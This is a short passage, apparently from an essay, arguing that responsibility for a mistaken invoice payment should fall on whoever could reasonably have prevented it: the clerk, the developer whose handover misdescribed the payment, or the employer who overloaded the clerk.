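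The stronger case is for dividing responsibility according to who could reasonably have prevented the failure. In the invoice example, the clerk should be responsible for choosing badly between options that the handover described correctly. If the handover showed the payment as still in the account when it had already left, the developer should pay for recovering the money. If the clerk approved the wrong amount on the 200th case the employer sent them that afternoon, the employer bears most of the responsibility.
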